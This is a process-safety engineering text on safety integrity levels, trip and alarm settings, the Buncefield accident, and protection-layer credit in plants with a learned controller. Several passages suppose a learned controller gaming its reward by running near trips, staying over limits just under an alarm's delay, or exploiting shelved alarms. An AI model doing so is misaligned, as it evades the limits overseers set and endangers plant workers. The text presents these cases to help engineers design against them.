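A correct setting is useless if the valve sticks. Engineers express the reliability of a SIF as its average probability of failure on demand, where a demand is an occasion on which it has to act. The risk reduction factor is one divided by that probability. IEC groups the results into four safety integrity levels (SILs):

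| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole function, from sensor to valve, so a SIL 3 logic unit connected to a poor valve does not make a SIL 3 function.

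A SIF in the process industry may go years without acting, and a fault can remain hidden until a demand or a test reveals it. For a SIF without duplicate parts, the average probability of failure is roughly the rate of hidden dangerous faults multiplied by half the time between tests. If such faults occur once in 100 years and technicians test the SIF every year, the probability is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The risk reduction factor is then 200, in the SIL 2 band. With a test every three years, the factor falls to 67, or SIL 1.

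This calculation works when demands are rare. IEC defines low-demand operation as no more than one demand a year. If demands occurred every month, a demand would usually follow a hidden fault before the yearly test could detect it. Hazardous events would then occur nearly as often as the SIF failed, about once in 100 years, and more frequent testing would do little to reduce them.

When demands come more than once a year, the 2003 guidance recommends a scale based on dangerous failures per hour, which the 2016 edition also permits. One failure in 100 years is about 1.1 in a million hours, which is SIL 1 on that scale. The same valve and sensor, tested every year, would qualify as SIL 2 when demands are rare but only as SIL 1 when they are frequent. A learned controller that caused several trips a year would place demands on the SIF more often than its designers assumed when they chose the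 equipment.

### Spurious trips and the pressure to move the setting

A spurious trip is a shutdown without a real danger, for example because a sensor has failed high. If a controller drives the pressure to 9.0 bar, the resulting trip is a genuine demand, but it stops production too.

Both kinds of shutdown carry risk. During a restart, temperatures and flows change quickly, operators do more by hand, and they may have to bypass some trips until the measurements reach their normal range. Heating and cooling the equipment also adds to its fatigue. IEC treats start-up after an emergency shutdown as a separate operating mode and requires the hazard assessment to consider start-up and shutdown. The specification must also state the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips for each SIF.

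Some measures against dangerous failure make spurious trips more common. Generowicz (2016), in *Functional safety*, explains that the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 generally required three shutoff valves in series for SIL 3. The third valve added cost and could stop production by closing accidentally, and many plants installed only two. The 2016 edition allows two but requires better evidence of their failure rates.

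Designers can avoid some of this conflict by requiring two of three sensors to agree before the plant trips, so that a single faulty sensor can neither cause a trip nor prevent one. If either of two sensors can trip the plant, one false high reading causes a shutdown.

Changing the controller's clamp can be an easier way to avoid shutdowns than raising the trip setting. Suppose the gas vessel has shut down several times and its managers want to raise the trip from 9.0 to 9.3 bar. With the existing valve, the pressure could then reach 9.8 bar before it stopped rising. A new valve that closed in 6 seconds instead of 12 would justify a setting of only 9.12 bar. Changing the clamp could keep the controller a tenth of a bar further from the trip, which is nearly the same gain, without a new valve.

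A learned controller could add to this pressure because its owners can calculate what each tenth of a bar is worth, but higher profit does not change any term in the formula. IEC requires an analysis of the effect on safety before anyone modifies a SIS, followed by a functional safety assessment and formal authorization.

### Separation from the learned controller

Plants normally keep the SIS apart from the basic process control system (BPCS). Unless the BPCS itself meets the safety standard, IEC requires engineers to make the SIS separate and independent enough that the BPCS cannot compromise the SIS's safety functions. The two systems may still exchange information, and they may share a device if an analysis shows that the risk is acceptable.

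Sharing a sensor between the controller and the safety trip is especially risky because one failure can both cause the demand and disable the protection. In an example from the Bureau of Indian Standards, one level sensor serves both the controller and the high-level trip. When the sensor fails low, the controller opens the valve to refill the vessel, and the trip does not detect the resulting high level. A learned controller that used the SIS pressure sensor as its main input would create this problem in the gas vessel.

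It is less of a problem for a learned controller to read SIS signals in addition to its own. The 2003 guidance allows SIS sensors to pass their signals to the BPCS through isolators, and notes that comparing the two sets of readings can reveal faults. The controller could use the middle of three readings to avoid acting on one bad sensor.

The guidance advises against sharing a valve between the control system and the SIS if the valve's failure would cause a demand on the SIS. Where they do share one, the SIS usually operates a solenoid valve that cuts off the power at the actuator. The shared valve then closes regardless of the position the controller commands, unless it is stuck.

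The BPCS should not be able to change the SIS. IEC requires bypass switches to be protected against unauthorized use and all bypasses to be logged. It also requires smart sensors to be write-protected unless a safety review permits otherwise. Only a controlled engineering procedure may enable write access to the SIS, though the standard allows the BPCS to write to specific SIS variables under suitable controls. The standard does not mention learned controllers here, but these rules clearly imply that a learned controller should have no write access to trip settings, delays or bypasses, either directly or through another program in the BPCS.

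A controller may also be able to change a trip indirectly. Some SIFs have different settings or bypasses for start-up and normal operation, so if the SIS takes the operating mode from the BPCS, a controller that can change the mode can in effect change the trip. Generowicz reports that poor separation between safety and other functions has been widespread, and that bypasses have contributed to many disasters. Plants should therefore test these connections and not rely on the drawings.

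The standard also restricts learning inside the SIS in a narrow case. When a plant justifies a programmable logic unit for SIL 2 by its record of previous use, the standard requires a formal assessment showing that the system does not use artificial intelligence. This requirement does not apply to controllers in the BPCS.

Separation prevents a learned controller from disabling the trip, but not from relying on it. Suppose that running close to the trip raises annual production by 1%, or 3.65 days' output, and that each trip stops production for two days. A controller rewarded only for production would run close to the trip even if this caused up to 1.8 trips a year, which is more than low-demand operation allows. It would be using the SIS for routine control, even though the SIS could fail on any demand.

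Engineers can prevent this by ending the controller's envelope well before the trip and by failing the controller in any simulated test where it causes a trip, whatever its total score. IEC requires the plant to monitor how often each SIF has to act in service, and why. If the specification is based on one demand in ten years and the controller causes one in its first month, its owners should switch it off until they understand why.

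## Alarm limits and the operator's time to respond

The gas vessel's trip takes about 20 seconds to stop the pressure rising. An operator usually needs minutes to respond, so the alarm has to be set well below the trip setting. The gap between them depends on how fast the process changes and how long a person takes to notice the alarm, find the cause and act.

### What counts as an alarm

ISA-18.2, the alarm management standard of the International Society of Automation (ISA), defines an alarm as any audible or visible signal that alerts an operator to a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) repeats this definition. A signal that requires no response from the operator is therefore not an alarm. A message that a learned controller has reached its clamp would count as an alarm only if the operator had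 to act on it. Otherwise it belongs among the non-alarm notifications, which ISA covers in a separate technical report.

ISA published the standard in 2009 and updated it in 2016. ISA planned to start on the next version in 2023, but ISA's *Basic Alarm Design* (2024) still gives 2016 as the latest update. The American National Standards Institute's store labels a listing of ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016) "historical", so a buyer should ask ISA whether there is a newer version.

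The international counterpart, IEC 62682, reached its second edition in December 2022, and IEC expects the text to stay stable until 2027. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) describes the changes as minor and takes them from the 2016 ISA edition. The standard covers every alarm that reaches the operator through the control system, including those from the safety instrumented system (SIS) and packaged equipment. It would very likely also cover alarms from a learned controller supplied by an outside vendor.

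### How rationalization sets the limit

In rationalization, a team reviews each proposed alarm and decides whether the plant needs it. *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), a guide to ISA-18.2 from the control system maker Siemens, lists the questions: whether the condition is abnormal, whether the operator must act to prevent a defined consequence, and whether another alarm already covers it. The team then chooses a limit and a priority for each alarm it keeps, basing the priority on how severe the consequence is and how much time the operator has.

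Siemens complains that too many project teams skip this step, switching on every alarm the control system offers and leaving the limits at 10%, 20%, 80% and 90% of the sensor's range. If the gas vessel's pressure sensor reads from 0 to 12 bar, the 80% alarm sounds at 9.6 bar, which is 0.6 bar above the trip and slightly above the safe operating limit. The 90% alarm, at 10.8 bar, sounds after the relief valve has opened.

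The team uses a master alarm database to record its reasoning, including the likely cause, the consequence, the correct response and the time available. Anyone installing a learned controller should read those entries before relying on the limits, because alarm limits, like trip settings, may be based on a smaller valve opening than the controller will use.

### The time an operator needs

IEC divides the operator's part into detecting the alarm, diagnosing the problem and responding. The process then takes some time to start recovering. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), written by British regulators, companies and trade unions, describes what can slow the operator down. Other alarms may hide the important one. Diagnosis takes longer when there is more than one fault, or when the operator has to ask a supervisor. To respond,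 the operator may have to radio a colleague, who puts on protective equipment and walks to a manual valve.

The group recommends walking through the task with the operators to find the minimum time the task takes, then adding an allowance for uncertainty, hesitation and communication problems. Operators may hesitate to shut something down if they expect criticism afterwards. An operator who has to override a controller that managers credit with higher profits could well hesitate for the same reason.

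The latest acceptable position for a high alarm follows from the same reasoning as the trip formula, with the trip setting in place of the hazard value:

Latest alarm limit = trip setting − (rate of rise × total response time) − measurement uncertainty

Suppose that in the gas vessel the operator takes 1 minute to notice the alarm, 2 to diagnose the problem and 2 to act, and that the pressure takes another minute to stop rising. With a slow fault that raises the pressure by 0.1 bar a minute, and 0.1 bar for measurement uncertainty, the result is:

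9.0 − (0.1 × 6) − 0.1 = 8.3 bar

The actual limit of 8.2 bar leaves one minute to spare. In the previous section's example, with the outlet blocked and the feed valve fully open, the pressure rises by 1.2 bar a minute. The formula then gives an alarm limit of 1.7 bar, far below the normal pressure of 7 bar. No alarm on this pressure can give the operator six minutes in that case, so the plant has to rely on the trip. An alarm at 8.2 bar gives the operator enough time only if the fault raises the pressure by less than about 0.12 bar a minute.

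### The British fuel tank example

In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed and exploded at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. Regulators and industry then formed the Buncefield Standards Task Group. Its final report, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Health and Safety Executive, 2007), shows how to set the levels in a storage tank.

The tank in the second worked example holds 10,000 m³ over a height of 20 m, or 500 m³ per metre. It fills at up to 1,200 m³ an hour, so the level rises by 0.04 m a minute. Inside the tank, a roof 0.25 m deep floats on the fuel. The overfill level is 19.5 m, because at that level the top of the roof would hit a stiffening spar 0.25 m below the top of the shell.

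The response times determine the other levels. The designers allow two minutes for the trip to stop the flow, during which the level rises 0.08 m, so they set the trip at 19.42 m. They allow five minutes, or 0.2 m, for the operator to respond to the alarm, so they set the alarm at 19.22 m. They allow another five minutes to end filling normally, so the normal fill level is 19.02 m.

The tank in the third example has a 22 m high shell and an external floating roof. It has no automatic trip, only a second alarm from an independent sensor. The company timed its emergency response in exercises, then adopted a cautious response time of ten minutes for every gap between level settings on every tank. At this tank's filling rate, the level rises about 0.4 m in ten minutes.

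| Level | Example 2 (m) | Time to the next level up | Example 3 (m) | Time to the next level up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfill | 19.50 | | 20.4 | |
| Trip (example 2) or second alarm (example 3) | 19.42 | 2 minutes | 20.0 | 10 minutes |
| Alarm | 19.22 | 5 minutes | 19.6 | 10 minutes |
| Normal fill | 19.02 | 5 minutes | 19.2 | 10 minutes |
| Warning to prepare to stop | None | | 18.8 | 10 minutes |

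The times in the second example look optimistic. The two minutes include time to close another valve from the control room if the trip fails, which leaves an operator very little time to notice the failure. The task group also calls the 0.08 m a bare minimum, because surges and thermal expansion may require more.

Longer response times reduce usable storage space. If the second tank used ten-minute gaps throughout, its normal fill level would drop from 19.02 m to 18.3 m, a loss of 360 m³, or 3.6% of the tank. A learned controller that managed filling would therefore have more capacity to use for every minute somebody cut from the assumed response time.

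In both examples, the engineers set the normal fill level last, after allowing for everything above it. The upper limit of a learned controller's envelope should come from the same calculation. For the second tank, the controller's target level at the end of filling should be no higher than 19.02 m.

The Process Safety Leadership Group's report replaced the task group's on 11 December 2009 (Ramsden, 2010, *Buncefield Process Safety Report*). It reprints the worked examples with the same levels and corrects one unit. The important change concerns automatic shutdown, which the task group described in 2007 as one option, leaving practical problems such as pressure surges in the pipeline to later work. Under the 2009 report, every large petrol tank should have overfill protection of at least SIL 1, preferably automatic and physically and electrically separate from the gauge. The owner of a petrol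 tank without a trip, like the one in the third example, would now have to show that its alternative is equally good.

### Buncefield: correct spacing with no working sensor

All these levels depend on measuring the fuel correctly. *Buncefield*, the COMAH Competent Authority's account of the accident, describes a tank that had a gauge with three high alarms and an independent switch above them. At 3:05 in the morning the gauge stuck, so its alarms could not sound. The switch should have stopped the filling but did not work, because the people who tested it did not know that its lever had to be padlocked in place. Petrol overflowed about two and a half hours later, and wider gaps between the levels would only have delayed this. The explosion that followed injured more than 40 people.

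The gauge had stuck 14 times in the previous three and a half months. Supervisors used the alarms to control routine filling, and sometimes let the level rise past them when storage was short. Everyone in the control room could change the alarm settings. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 m³ an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. A gap that gives five minutes at the lower rate gives only three at the higher one, so the worked examples use the maximum rate.

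A learned controller that relied on the same gauge would also have kept filling the tank, because the frozen reading would have indicated spare capacity. Later versions of the gauging software could raise an alarm when the level disagreed with the filling data, and a plant should run a similar check outside the learned policy. The check needs a flow measurement, which the Buncefield supervisors did not have for the pipeline that filled the tank.

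### How often operators fail to respond

Operators sometimes fail to respond to an alarm even when they have enough time, and published estimates of the probability of failure differ by a factor of a thousand. The Health and Safety Executive collected several in 2007. A handbook for American nuclear plants gave 1 failure in 10,000 alarms for a single operator at a control panel. A textbook on risk analysis gave 1 in 10 when the operator has 10 minutes to respond, and 1 in 100 with 40 minutes. The task group used a failure probability of 0.1 for alarms from the tank gauge and 0.017 for an independent alarm, and thought the nuclear figures showed that its values were conservative.

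In 2009 the Process Safety Leadership Group was stricter, saying that an analyst should assume the response to an ordinary alarm fails at least 1 time in 10, and more often if the operator is under time pressure. Anyone claiming a lower failure rate has to build the whole function, from sensor to valve, to IEC 61511 and have a specialist assess the operator's part. Even then, the group thought an operator was unlikely to be suitable as part of overfill protection rated above SIL 1.

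The stricter rule is more sensible for most plants. The nuclear figures show what operators can achieve with good design and adequate staffing, but they are little help in estimating how operators will perform in a busy control room with hundreds of other alarms. Even 0.1 may be optimistic for the second fuel tank, because the textbook gives that figure for ten minutes and the operator has only five to respond.

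Suppose slow faults push the gas vessel's pressure to the alarm once a year, and each would cause a trip unless an operator responded. If operators fail to respond 1 time in 10, these faults cause a trip about once in ten years. If a learned controller pushes the pressure to the alarm ten times a year, and an operator must act each time to prevent a trip, the same failure rate results in one trip a year. This is the highest rate that IEC 61511 treats as low demand. Whether a risk analysis may count the alarm also depends on how much equipment the alarm shares with the control system.

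### Deadband and delay

A reading that hovers around the alarm limit can set off the same alarm dozens of times an hour. Engineers use two settings to prevent this. The deadband is the distance that the reading has to move back from the limit before the alarm clears. A delay makes the alarm wait until the reading has stayed beyond the limit for a certain time, and a second delay can postpone clearing in the same way. Siemens reproduces these starting values from the standard:

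| Measurement | Deadband (share of sensor range) | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | 5% | 15 |
| Level | 5% | 60 |
| Pressure | 2% | 15 |
| Temperature | 1% | 60 |

According to Siemens, a study by an industry consortium found that delays, together with other configuration changes, reduced the number of alarms by 45–90%.

Both settings affect the margin around an alarm. In the gas vessel, 2% of a 12-bar range is 0.24 bar, so an alarm that sounds at 8.2 bar clears at 7.96 bar. If a learned controller held the pressure at 8.0 bar, it would be below the alarm limit, but after one brief peak above 8.2 bar the alarm would stay on indefinitely. The delay also uses up response time. In 15 seconds, the slow fault raises the pressure by only 0.025 bar, but the blocked outlet raises it by 0.3 bar.

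The starting values can be badly wrong for a particular plant, and Siemens advises engineers to use their own judgement. If the second fuel tank's gauge has a range of 20 m, a 5% deadband is 1 m. The alarm would sound at 19.22 m and clear at 18.22 m, well below the normal fill level. The plant would have to pump out 500 m³ of fuel to clear each alarm. A 60-second delay would use up one of the operator's five minutes to respond.

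An alarm delay can also train a learned controller to exceed the limit for short periods. If the training score subtracts points for every alarm, and the alarm sounds only after the pressure has been over the limit for 15 seconds, the controller can go over for 14 seconds at a time without penalty. It could do this repeatedly without alerting the operators. Engineers can avoid this by basing the penalty on the pressure instead of the alarm signal.

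### Alarms that change with the operating mode

A single alarm limit rarely suits every way of running a plant. A low-flow alarm, for example, is useful while a pump runs but not after someone has switched the pump off. Siemens reports that in many control rooms more than half of the standing alarms come from motors that are not running. State-based alarming prevents this by changing or suppressing alarms according to the state of the equipment. In a batch process, the alarms can change with each phase of the recipe.

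The controller's envelope then has to change when the alarm limits change. Suppose the gas vessel runs at 4 bar overnight with the alarm at 5 bar, and at 7 bar during the day with the alarm at 8.2 bar. In the morning, the alarm limit has to rise before the controller raises the pressure, or the operators get a false alarm every day. In the evening, the controller's upper limit should fall first, and the alarm limit should follow once the pressure is below 5 bar.

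A learned policy may infer the operating mode from the measurements, and this can differ from the mode in the alarm system. The controller would then run at daytime pressure with night-time alarms, or at night-time pressure with an alarm more than 4 bar away. The controller and the alarm system should take the mode from one source. The controller should not be able to choose the mode that selects its alarms, for the same reason that it should have no influence over the mode used for trips.

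### Where to place the alarm

Practitioners disagree about how close to normal operation an alarm should be. Stearns, the Honeywell specialist who wants operating and alarm limits to match, would in effect place it at the edge of normal operation, which gives the operator the most time to respond. In a slow fault, an alarm at 7.6 bar in the gas vessel would sound 13 minutes before the trip, after allowing 0.1 bar for measurement uncertainty. But it would be only 0.1 bar above the controller's envelope, so ordinary disturbances would set it off.

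Moving the alarm outward to 8.6 bar would make false alarms rare, but it would leave the operator three minutes for a response that takes six. The alarm would then come too late in the slow fault it was meant for, even if the operator did everything right.

The response time rules out any alarm setting above 8.3 bar. Below that, the choice depends on how much the pressure normally varies. For fuel tanks, the Process Safety Leadership Group recommends a normal fill level close enough to the alarm for operators to detect overfilling quickly, but far enough away that surges and thermal expansion do not trigger it. The group adds that a gap may discourage people from using the alarm to control filling.

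Plants can also separate the early warning from the alarm. In the third fuel tank example, a message at 18.8 m prompts operators to prepare to stop the transfer, and the alarm follows at 19.6 m. The alarm has to look and sound clearly different from the message because it needs a more urgent response. The early message adds little safety, since it normally comes from the same gauge, but it provides the warning that advocates of early alarms want without making the alarm less credible.

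If no alarm limit both avoids nuisance alarms and gives the operator enough time to respond, the plant could install a remotely operated valve to shorten the response, or automate the response entirely. As with unwanted trips, lowering the top of the learned controller's envelope may be easier.

### A learned controller close to the alarm

Suppose the gas vessel is more profitable at higher pressure, so engineers raise the top of the controller's envelope from 7.5 to 8.1 bar. The pressure fluctuates by up to 0.2 bar around its target, so about six times a day it now stays above the 8.2 bar alarm limit long enough to sound the alarm, then falls back by itself. That makes about 2,200 alarms a year, of which perhaps one comes from a real fault.

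Operators would soon learn to wait and see. In a slow fault, they have seven minutes to respond and need six, so if they wait three minutes before investigating, the remaining four are not enough. The alarm limit is still calculated correctly, but operators now respond too late to prevent the trip. Siemens lists frequent false alarms among the main reasons why operators ignore alarms. During the upset before an explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, operators gave up on the alarm system because they found it more of a hindrance than a help.

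People then look for a way to silence the alarm. They can raise its limit, lengthen its delay or shelve it, which hides it for a set time. Shelving is legitimate for a faulty sensor, and a good system lists shelved alarms and restores each one automatically. But if operators shelve an alarm every shift because a controller keeps triggering it, they lose its protection for most of the day. Siemens also describes plants where the settings change from one operator to the next because nobody controls the changes, much as happened at Buncefield.

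The controller may also respond to these changes. If it continues to learn from plant data and its score includes a penalty for alarms, raising or shelving the alarm removes the penalty. Higher pressure then looks more profitable, so the controller raises the pressure, and the alarms return at the new limit. A fixed pressure limit in the score, which only a formal change procedure can alter, would prevent this cycle.

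If a learned controller handles most disturbances by itself, operators rarely see the alarm and get little practice responding to it. The Process Safety Leadership Group warns that on a well-run site an operator may never have met the situation before, and recommends regular training or drills. The remaining alarms will tend to come from disturbances the controller could not handle, so they may be harder to diagnose than the alarms operators saw before it was installed.

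The operator also has to work out what the controller is doing. If the operator reduces the feed to lower the pressure, the controller may open another valve to restore production. The written response should therefore specify whether to switch the controller off first. Alternatively, the control system could hand over to ordinary loops automatically at, say, 7.8 bar, so that the operator is already dealing with familiar equipment when the alarm sounds at 8.2 bar.

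The company in the third fuel tank example reviews its measured response times whenever a relevant change occurs. Switching on a learned controller is a relevant change, so the plant should repeat its timed exercises with the controller running. If operators now need eight minutes instead of six, the highest acceptable alarm limit falls from 8.3 to 8.1 bar. The plant should also compare the number of alarms before and after the change. If the number rises, the plant should first lower the top of the controller's envelope. With the top back at 7.5 bar, the same fluctuations of 0.2 bar would peak at 7.7 bar and not trigger the alarm.

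## Why basic control limits earn little protection-layer credit

Several of the gas vessel's limits run inside the basic process control system (BPCS). A clamp keeps the pressure target at or below 7.5 bar, and an alarm sounds at 8.2 bar. Suppose engineers also program an override that closes the feed valve whenever the pressure passes 8.5 bar, regardless of the main controller's output. Each would stop some upsets before the trip at 9.0 bar has to act. But if the control system itself caused the upset, a risk analyst may count at most one of them as a protection layer, and often none.

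### The arithmetic

Analysts commonly use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how reliable a trip must be. Several chemical companies developed the method in the 1990s, and the first textbook appeared in 2001. Two of its principal authors later co-wrote *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), which describes LOPA as a set of rigid rules that make a very simple calculation valid to within an order of magnitude.

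The analyst takes one cause and one consequence at a time. The cause, or initiating event, has a frequency per year, and each protection has a probability of failure on demand (PFD):

Event frequency = initiating event frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

The company sets a target for the event frequency, which is lower for more serious consequences. In *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety*, Foord, Gulland and colleagues (2004) explain how to find the risk reduction factor that the safety instrumented function (SIF) must supply. The analyst leaves the safety instrumented system (SIS) out of the formula, adds up the results for all the causes of the same event, and divides the total by the target.

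If the gas vessel's pressure control loop fails once in ten years and drives the feed valve open, and the company accepts a rupture no more than once in 100,000 years, the protections together must reduce the frequency by a factor of 0.1 / 0.00001 = 10,000. The relief valve would normally provide part of this reduction, but the calculation omits it for now.

If the analyst gives the clamp, the override and the alarm a risk reduction factor of 10 each, the BPCS supplies 1,000 and the SIS only has to supply the remaining 10, the minimum for safety integrity level (SIL) 1. The analyst has then counted a few lines of configuration as a substitute for most of the risk reduction the SIS would otherwise have to provide.

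### What makes a layer independent

The formula multiplies probabilities, which is correct only if the failures are independent. Two protections that each fail 1 time in 10 will both fail 1 time in 100 if their failures are independent. If a stuck sensor they share causes every failure, both will fail 1 time in 10, so the second protection adds nothing. Bridges and Dowell therefore treat independence as the fundamental rule of LOPA. Where layers are not independent, they want analysts to use a fault tree, a diagram that traces how combinations of component failures lead to the event.

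In a Kenexis podcast, Ed Marszal lists seven factors for a protection layer, two of which concern reliability and availability. The layer must also be designed for the specific hazard and be independent of the hazard's cause and of the other layers. People must be able to audit and test it, nobody should be able to tamper with it, and changes to it must go through a formal procedure. For control functions, Purdue University adds that the layer must completely mitigate the hazard and run in automatic mode whenever the hazard could occur.

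The gas vessel's three control limits do badly on these tests. The clamp limits the target, which stays at a normal 7 bar in this scenario, so the clamp does nothing when a loop failure raises the pressure. The override closes the same feed valve that the loop controls, so it cannot help if the loop failed because that valve stuck open. If the loop failed because a pressure sensor read low, and the override and the alarm use the same sensor, neither will act.

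Under IEC's 2003 guidance, an alarm can reduce the demands on a SIF only if its sensor is not part of the SIS and does not serve a control loop whose failure would cause the demand. The plant also needs a written response, enough time to carry it out, and trained operators. Purdue suggests about 20 minutes between the alarm and the hazardous condition. In the gas vessel's slow fault, the pressure takes 13 minutes to rise from the alarm at 8.2 bar to the safe operating limit of 9.5 bar, so by Purdue's figure the alarm would earn no credit even if it had its own sensor.

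Bridges and Dowell also let analysts count each work group, such as an operating shift, only once in a scenario, so a second alarm for the same operators would not add another factor of 10.

### The limits in IEC 61511

IEC 61511 mostly leaves the choice of risk analysis method to the plant, but it limits how much an analyst may rely on a basic process control system (BPCS) that does not meet the standard.

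| Clause (2016 edition) | Rule |
|---|---|
| 8.2.2 | The analyst may not assume that dangerous BPCS failures start an accident sequence less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour |
| 9.3.2 | A BPCS protection layer may claim a risk reduction factor of at most 10 |
| 9.3.4 | If the BPCS caused the event, only one BPCS layer may count; otherwise, up to two may count |
| 9.3.5 | Each layer must be separate enough from the cause and from the other layer to achieve the factor claimed |
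| 9.4 | The plant must assess failures that could affect several layers, or a layer and the BPCS, at the same time |

The hourly figure in clause 8.2.2 equals 0.088 failures a year, or about one every 11 years. Most companies round it to 0.1 a year. According to the IEC guidance, a lower figure would fall in the range the standard reserves for safety functions, so the limit keeps people from placing high confidence in systems that do not meet the standard. The cap of 10 in clause 9.3.2 has a similar effect, since SIL 1 begins just above it.

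The LOPA textbook from AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives a similar value. It reports that values for the BPCS's probability of failure on demand range from 0.1 to 0.01 in the literature and in industry, and it uses 0.1. Some control functions may therefore reduce risk by more than a factor of 10, but the analyst cannot take credit for the extra reduction without treating them as safety functions.

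Clause 9.3.4 changes the gas vessel's calculation because the control loop caused the event:

| BPCS protections counted | Factor from the BPCS | Factor left for the SIS | Demand on the SIS design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp, override and alarm | 1,000 | 10 | Bottom edge of SIL 1 |
| One independent layer | 10 | 1,000 | Boundary of SIL 2 and SIL 3 |
| None, because all of them depend on the failed part | 1 | 10,000 | Boundary of SIL 3 and SIL 4 |

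The yearly-tested SIF described earlier supplies a factor of 200. If three control limits are also counted, the calculated frequency of a rupture is once in 2 million years, twenty times better than the target. Counting only one limit for the same equipment gives once in 20,000 years, which is five times worse than the target.

Engineers can close this gap in several ways, such as counting the vessel's relief valve as a protection layer. The AIChE textbook uses a failure probability of 0.01 for a relief valve, which would reduce the factor required of the SIS from 1,000 to 10 if the valve can handle the flow from a fully open feed valve. But maintenance crews often close the isolation valves around a relief valve and can forget to reopen them. Several companies found this had happened 1–4% of the time, even with tags on the valves. Bridges and colleagues therefore recommend a failure probability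 of 0.1 for relief valves with isolation valves until the site shows that its people rarely make this mistake. At 0.1, the SIS would need a factor of 100.

If a plant has no relief valve or other non-instrumented protection for an event, and its instruments must reduce the risk by a factor of 10,000 or more, the 2016 edition requires it to reconsider a safer process design or protection that does not depend on instruments, according to Kenexis. The plant must also re-examine failures that the instrumented layers have in common. It may keep the arrangement only as a last resort, and must then quantify those shared failures. Kenexis gives the example of a refinery hydrocracker reactor where only instruments protect against a runaway reaction that could release a large quantity of hydrocarbons and hydrogen.

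Foord and colleagues regard the need for a SIF with a safety integrity level (SIL) of 3 or 4 as a sign that the process may need redesigning. Of the 300 functions they assessed on a fairly typical offshore gas platform, 281 needed no SIL, 18 needed SIL 1 and one needed SIL 2.

### The fired heater

Marszal illustrates the rules with a fired heater, in which burners heat a liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes overheat and may burst. A burst may do little damage if the tubes carry water, but it could kill people in a hydrocracker, where the tubes can contain hydrogen, hydrocarbons and hydrogen sulfide at more than 1,000 psi (about 70 bar).

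The standard protection is a SIF that shuts off the fuel when the flow is low. Restarting the heater is slow because operators have to purge the firebox of gas and relight the burners in sequence. Meanwhile, the product may go off specification, or a downstream column may need restarting too. Since the tubes usually survive for a while without flow, some plants delay the trip and first have the BPCS turn the fuel valve down to "minimum fire", a flame too small to damage the tubes. If the flow returns, the heater can resume without a restart. The BPCS also has an alarm for high tube temperature, to which an operator can respond.

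How much these protections are worth depends on why the flow stopped:

| Cause of low flow | Minimum fire | Tube temperature alarm | Total factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flow control loop fails | Not counted | Counted | 10 |
| The feed pump fails | Counted | Counted | 100 |

When the flow loop fails, the basic process control system (BPCS) has already caused the event, so the analyst may count only one of its protections, either minimum fire or the alarm. Minimum fire usually relies on the same flow sensor as the failed loop, so the alarm is usually the only one that can count.

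A pump that operators start with a switch in the field can fail without any fault in the BPCS, so both protections may count. They would not both count for a variable-speed pump under BPCS control, because a BPCS fault could stop the pump. The two protections also need different output devices. If the operator responds to the alarm by turning down the fuel valve that the other protection uses, a stuck valve would defeat both.

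The SIF has to cover both causes. Suppose each occurs once in ten years and the target is again 10⁻⁵ a year. Before the SIF acts, the flow loop contributes 0.1 / 10 = 0.01 events a year and the pump contributes 0.1 / 100 = 0.001. The total is 0.011, so the SIF must reduce the event frequency by a factor of 1,100. The flow loop accounts for almost all of the total, although both causes are equally common. Improving the pump would barely change the requirement, but adding a non-BPCS protection against loop failure could reduce it considerably.

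### What BPCS layers share

A strict reading of independence would allow only one BPCS item per scenario, whether a cause or a protection. Marszal says the committee considered this too restrictive and settled on two. He had reached the same number using fault trees in work he presented in 2003. If two BPCS layers share only the processor, they can still achieve a combined factor of 100, but the shared parts keep them from reaching 1,000.

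Suppose, hypothetically, that the separate parts of each layer fail 1 time in 10 and the shared processor fails 1 time in 1,000. Two layers then fail together with a probability of about 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.001 = 0.011, a risk reduction factor of 91. If the layers were fully independent, a third would raise the factor to 1,000, but with the shared processor the probability is 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002, a factor of 500. The factor can never exceed 1,000, however many layers engineers add, because all of them stop when the processor does. If the first two layers also shared a sensor that failed 2% of the time, their combined factor would be only about 32.

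Bridges and colleagues are stricter and want two BPCS layers to have separate processor cards as well as separate sensors, input cards, output cards and valves, so that the layers share only the backplane the cards plug into. Under their rule, the fired heater's two protections would not get credit for a factor of 100 for a pump failure if both ran on one processor.

Marszal's more lenient rule seems adequate for hardware failures, provided the processor is as reliable as he assumes. But the notes to clause 9.3.5 also list programming networks, program databases, engineering tools, operator displays and bypass tools as things that layers may share. Two processor cards often receive their programs from one engineering workstation, and separate cards will not help if an engineer loads a faulty configuration onto both. The plant therefore has to look for mistakes that could disable both layers,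 whichever rule it follows for processors.

A backup processor does not solve the problem either. Many control systems have one, and suppliers often call this redundancy. Marszal calls it hot standby, because the backup takes over only if the system detects that the primary has failed. If the primary freezes an output and the system does not detect the fault, the backup does not take over. A redundant safety controller instead has several processors that continuously do the same work and compare results. The notes to clause 9.3.5 exclude a hot backup from counting as independent because it shares parts with the primary, such as the backplane, the diagnostic software and the mechanism that transfers control.

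Separate instruments can also fail for the same reason. In Marszal's example, two flow sensors have their own connections to the pipe, but the same deposits can plug both connections. Deposits could also block a relief valve and nearby SIS sensors. If a single switch bypasses several protections, a technician who forgets to reset it leaves them all disabled. Clause 9.4 calls for the plant to consider such failures and examine how diverse and how far apart the protections are.

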